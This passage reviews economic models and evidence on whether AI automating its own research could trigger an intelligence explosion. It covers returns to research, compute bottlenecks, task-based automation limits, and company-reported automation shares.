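In both models, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on wages. The models disagree about whether computing can replace researchers because they measure its price differently. One uses the price of an arithmetic operation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Since companies spent a larger share on computing as it became cheaper, this suggests they were using it in place of people. The other uses the price of a near-full-size experiment, which rose faster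 than wages because the companies' largest AI models grew faster than computing became cheaper. Since companies spent a larger share on experiments even as they became more expensive, they probably could not easily use people instead.

Suppose computing and researchers matter equally at the start, and AI then multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand on the same machines. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is 2.58, research output rises about 330-fold. If it is 0.5, output less than doubles, and if it is zero, output does not rise.

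In the second model, computing power remains a bottleneck even as software becomes more efficient. Any given experiment needs less computing power, but the company can also train a more powerful model on the same machines, and a test close to the new model's scale takes up as much of their capacity as before. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In their first model, the condition for an explosion is the same as r > 1.

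The data cannot show which model is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

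Forethought gives several reasons to think that researchers could manage with fewer large experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find mistakes before running a test, choose more informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on things that need little computing power, such as prompts and harnesses.

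Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for small experiments, but the result is the same if the ability to extrapolate from them stays fixed. If a test at a thousandth of full size is always good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests, but the number still stops growing. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. Methods such as the transformer, whose advantage is slight in small models but huge in large ones, suggest this could be difficult.

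Training also takes time, often three months or more for the largest models. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes a third as long as the last, all the runs together take only three months. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as efficiency kept rising fast enough to allow both larger models and shorter runs.

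### Doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could continue long enough to matter as much as many writers expect. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the further claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers that claim extraordinary and in need of correspondingly strong evidence.

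One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping up with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems, not from the people working on them.

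But r already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and it was high in Thorstad's example of chips. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times over those years while annual research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. Forethought mentions similar figures for hardware, between 5 and 7. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without r falling below 1. This doesn't show that chips designing chips would have set off an explosion, because the research also needed ever more expensive equipment.

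Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the inputs that drive it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. The strength of this argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. A chess rating rises by the same number of points each time a player's odds of winning are multiplied by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Still, Thorstad is right that someone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence should say what it would consist of. Using research output instead of intelligence as the measure avoids this problem in the models above.

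His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process enormously and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Every model so far assumes that AI can do all the research, and the acceleration might be very different if some of the research still needed people.

Thorstad finds the positive arguments for an explosion too weak to overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability produce large differences in what people design, citing the contrast between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available. It is weak evidence that a machine could repeat the gain many times in a row.

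### When enough freshmen equal a leading researcher

All these models measure research in units of labour, and enough units from weak researchers equal any number from strong ones. Tadepalli points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible and builds a model that doesn't imply it.

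He divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. If AI can't do a task, running more copies of a model doesn't help, so people have to do it.

Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. In Tadepalli's central case, if AI can do half the tasks, research can become at most about six times as productive as it would be with human researchers alone, however efficient the AI is. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times. The people doing the remaining tasks limit the overall pace of research, which is the bottleneck Thorstad describes.

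Greater capability alone can't sustain growth either, but for a different reason. A fixed stock of computers can do only a fixed amount of work unless AI becomes more efficient. Suppose the computers can do ten times as much work as the human researchers. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing has to cover more of them. Total output can never exceed 11 times what the people could do alone, even if AI can eventually do nearly everything.

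An explosion therefore requires two returns to be above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both efficiency and the limit set by human-only tasks. The smaller return determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research staff at leading companies, both on a logarithmic scale:

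0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while staff grew about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure averages several estimates that disagree widely. The return would be about 1.4 if estimated only from the falling price of answering science questions, and about 0.1 if estimated only from improvements that don't depend on scale.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. He assumes that models can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, based on how working time divides between short and long tasks in METR's collection. If people still did half the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% and the next with 8%. After removing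 the growth due to more computing, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

That estimate is a long extrapolation from little evidence. It comes from 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took them more than four hours and none took more than about 18, whereas AI research projects often take months.

To allow for uncertainty in every input, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations:

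| Measure | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

In 49% of the simulations, both returns were above 1 and an explosion occurred. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor to give a probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

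The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, both returns could be well above 1 and progress would still stall. The model also doesn't cover fully automated research, because it assumes that some tasks always need people. If AI became better than the best human at choosing what to work on, the model would count this only as more efficient work on that task. It therefore still treats enough adequate work on a task as equal to outstanding work, which is the problem with the freshmen on a smaller scale. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

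### What the companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of approved code that AI writes at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic calculated the second figure by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes and rating how far AI has automated it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

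These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast AI improves. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, and arithmetic suggests why. If AI does 26% of the work instantly and people spend all the time they save on the other 74%, the work as a whole goes at most 35% faster. AI would have to do at least half the work to double the pace.

Better AI coding may also do little to speed up the parts of research that delay the rest. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The gains from AI's own discoveries can be small too. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the time to train language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% cuts.

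Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out whether present gains are large enough to keep progress accelerating. They add up two effects that a 1% improvement in algorithms has on the search for the next improvement. The direct effect includes ideas getting harder to find. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. If the two together raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, progress accelerates without any growth in computing or human staff.

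They measure AI capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests on one scale. They calculate that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. Because these gains compound, a ten-point rise would have to make research four times as productive, but at the present rate it would make it only 2.4 times as productive.

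Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but they don't rule one out in the near future because they find that the gain per point has been rising. They describe the 9% as a rough calculation, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their argument. Chan and colleagues mainly ask governments to prepare, and to make companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. Those figures would show much more directly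 than Whitfill and Wu's data whether experiments are the bottleneck.

### Acceleration for a time and growth without limit

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up even when inputs don't grow. They stress that this acceleration can be temporary, because returns can fall as work runs into a shortage of data, computing power or people. AI may also get rapidly better at optimising AI software but improve much less at other work.

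A formula can fit past acceleration well and still give an absurd forecast. Thorstad's example is a model published in 1960, when the world's population was growing faster and faster. If the trend had continued, the population would have become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

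On fixed hardware, r cannot stay above 1 forever, because it must reach zero at the ceiling. Forethought and Chan and colleagues both accept this, so they do not treat the infinite progress in their equations as a prediction. They think progress could accelerate for a period and stop accelerating somewhere below the ceiling, but nobody knows how far away that is.

Such a period could still change a great deal. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month and r is then 1.6. If r stayed there, the equation with growth proportional to A^(r − 1) would give infinite progress in just under three months. If r instead falls by 0.2 after each further doubling, progress speeds up until software is doubling every 13 days, then slows down. After about five months, a doubling again takes a month, and the same computers are running software 256 times as good. In both cases, measurements in the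 second month would show progress accelerating.
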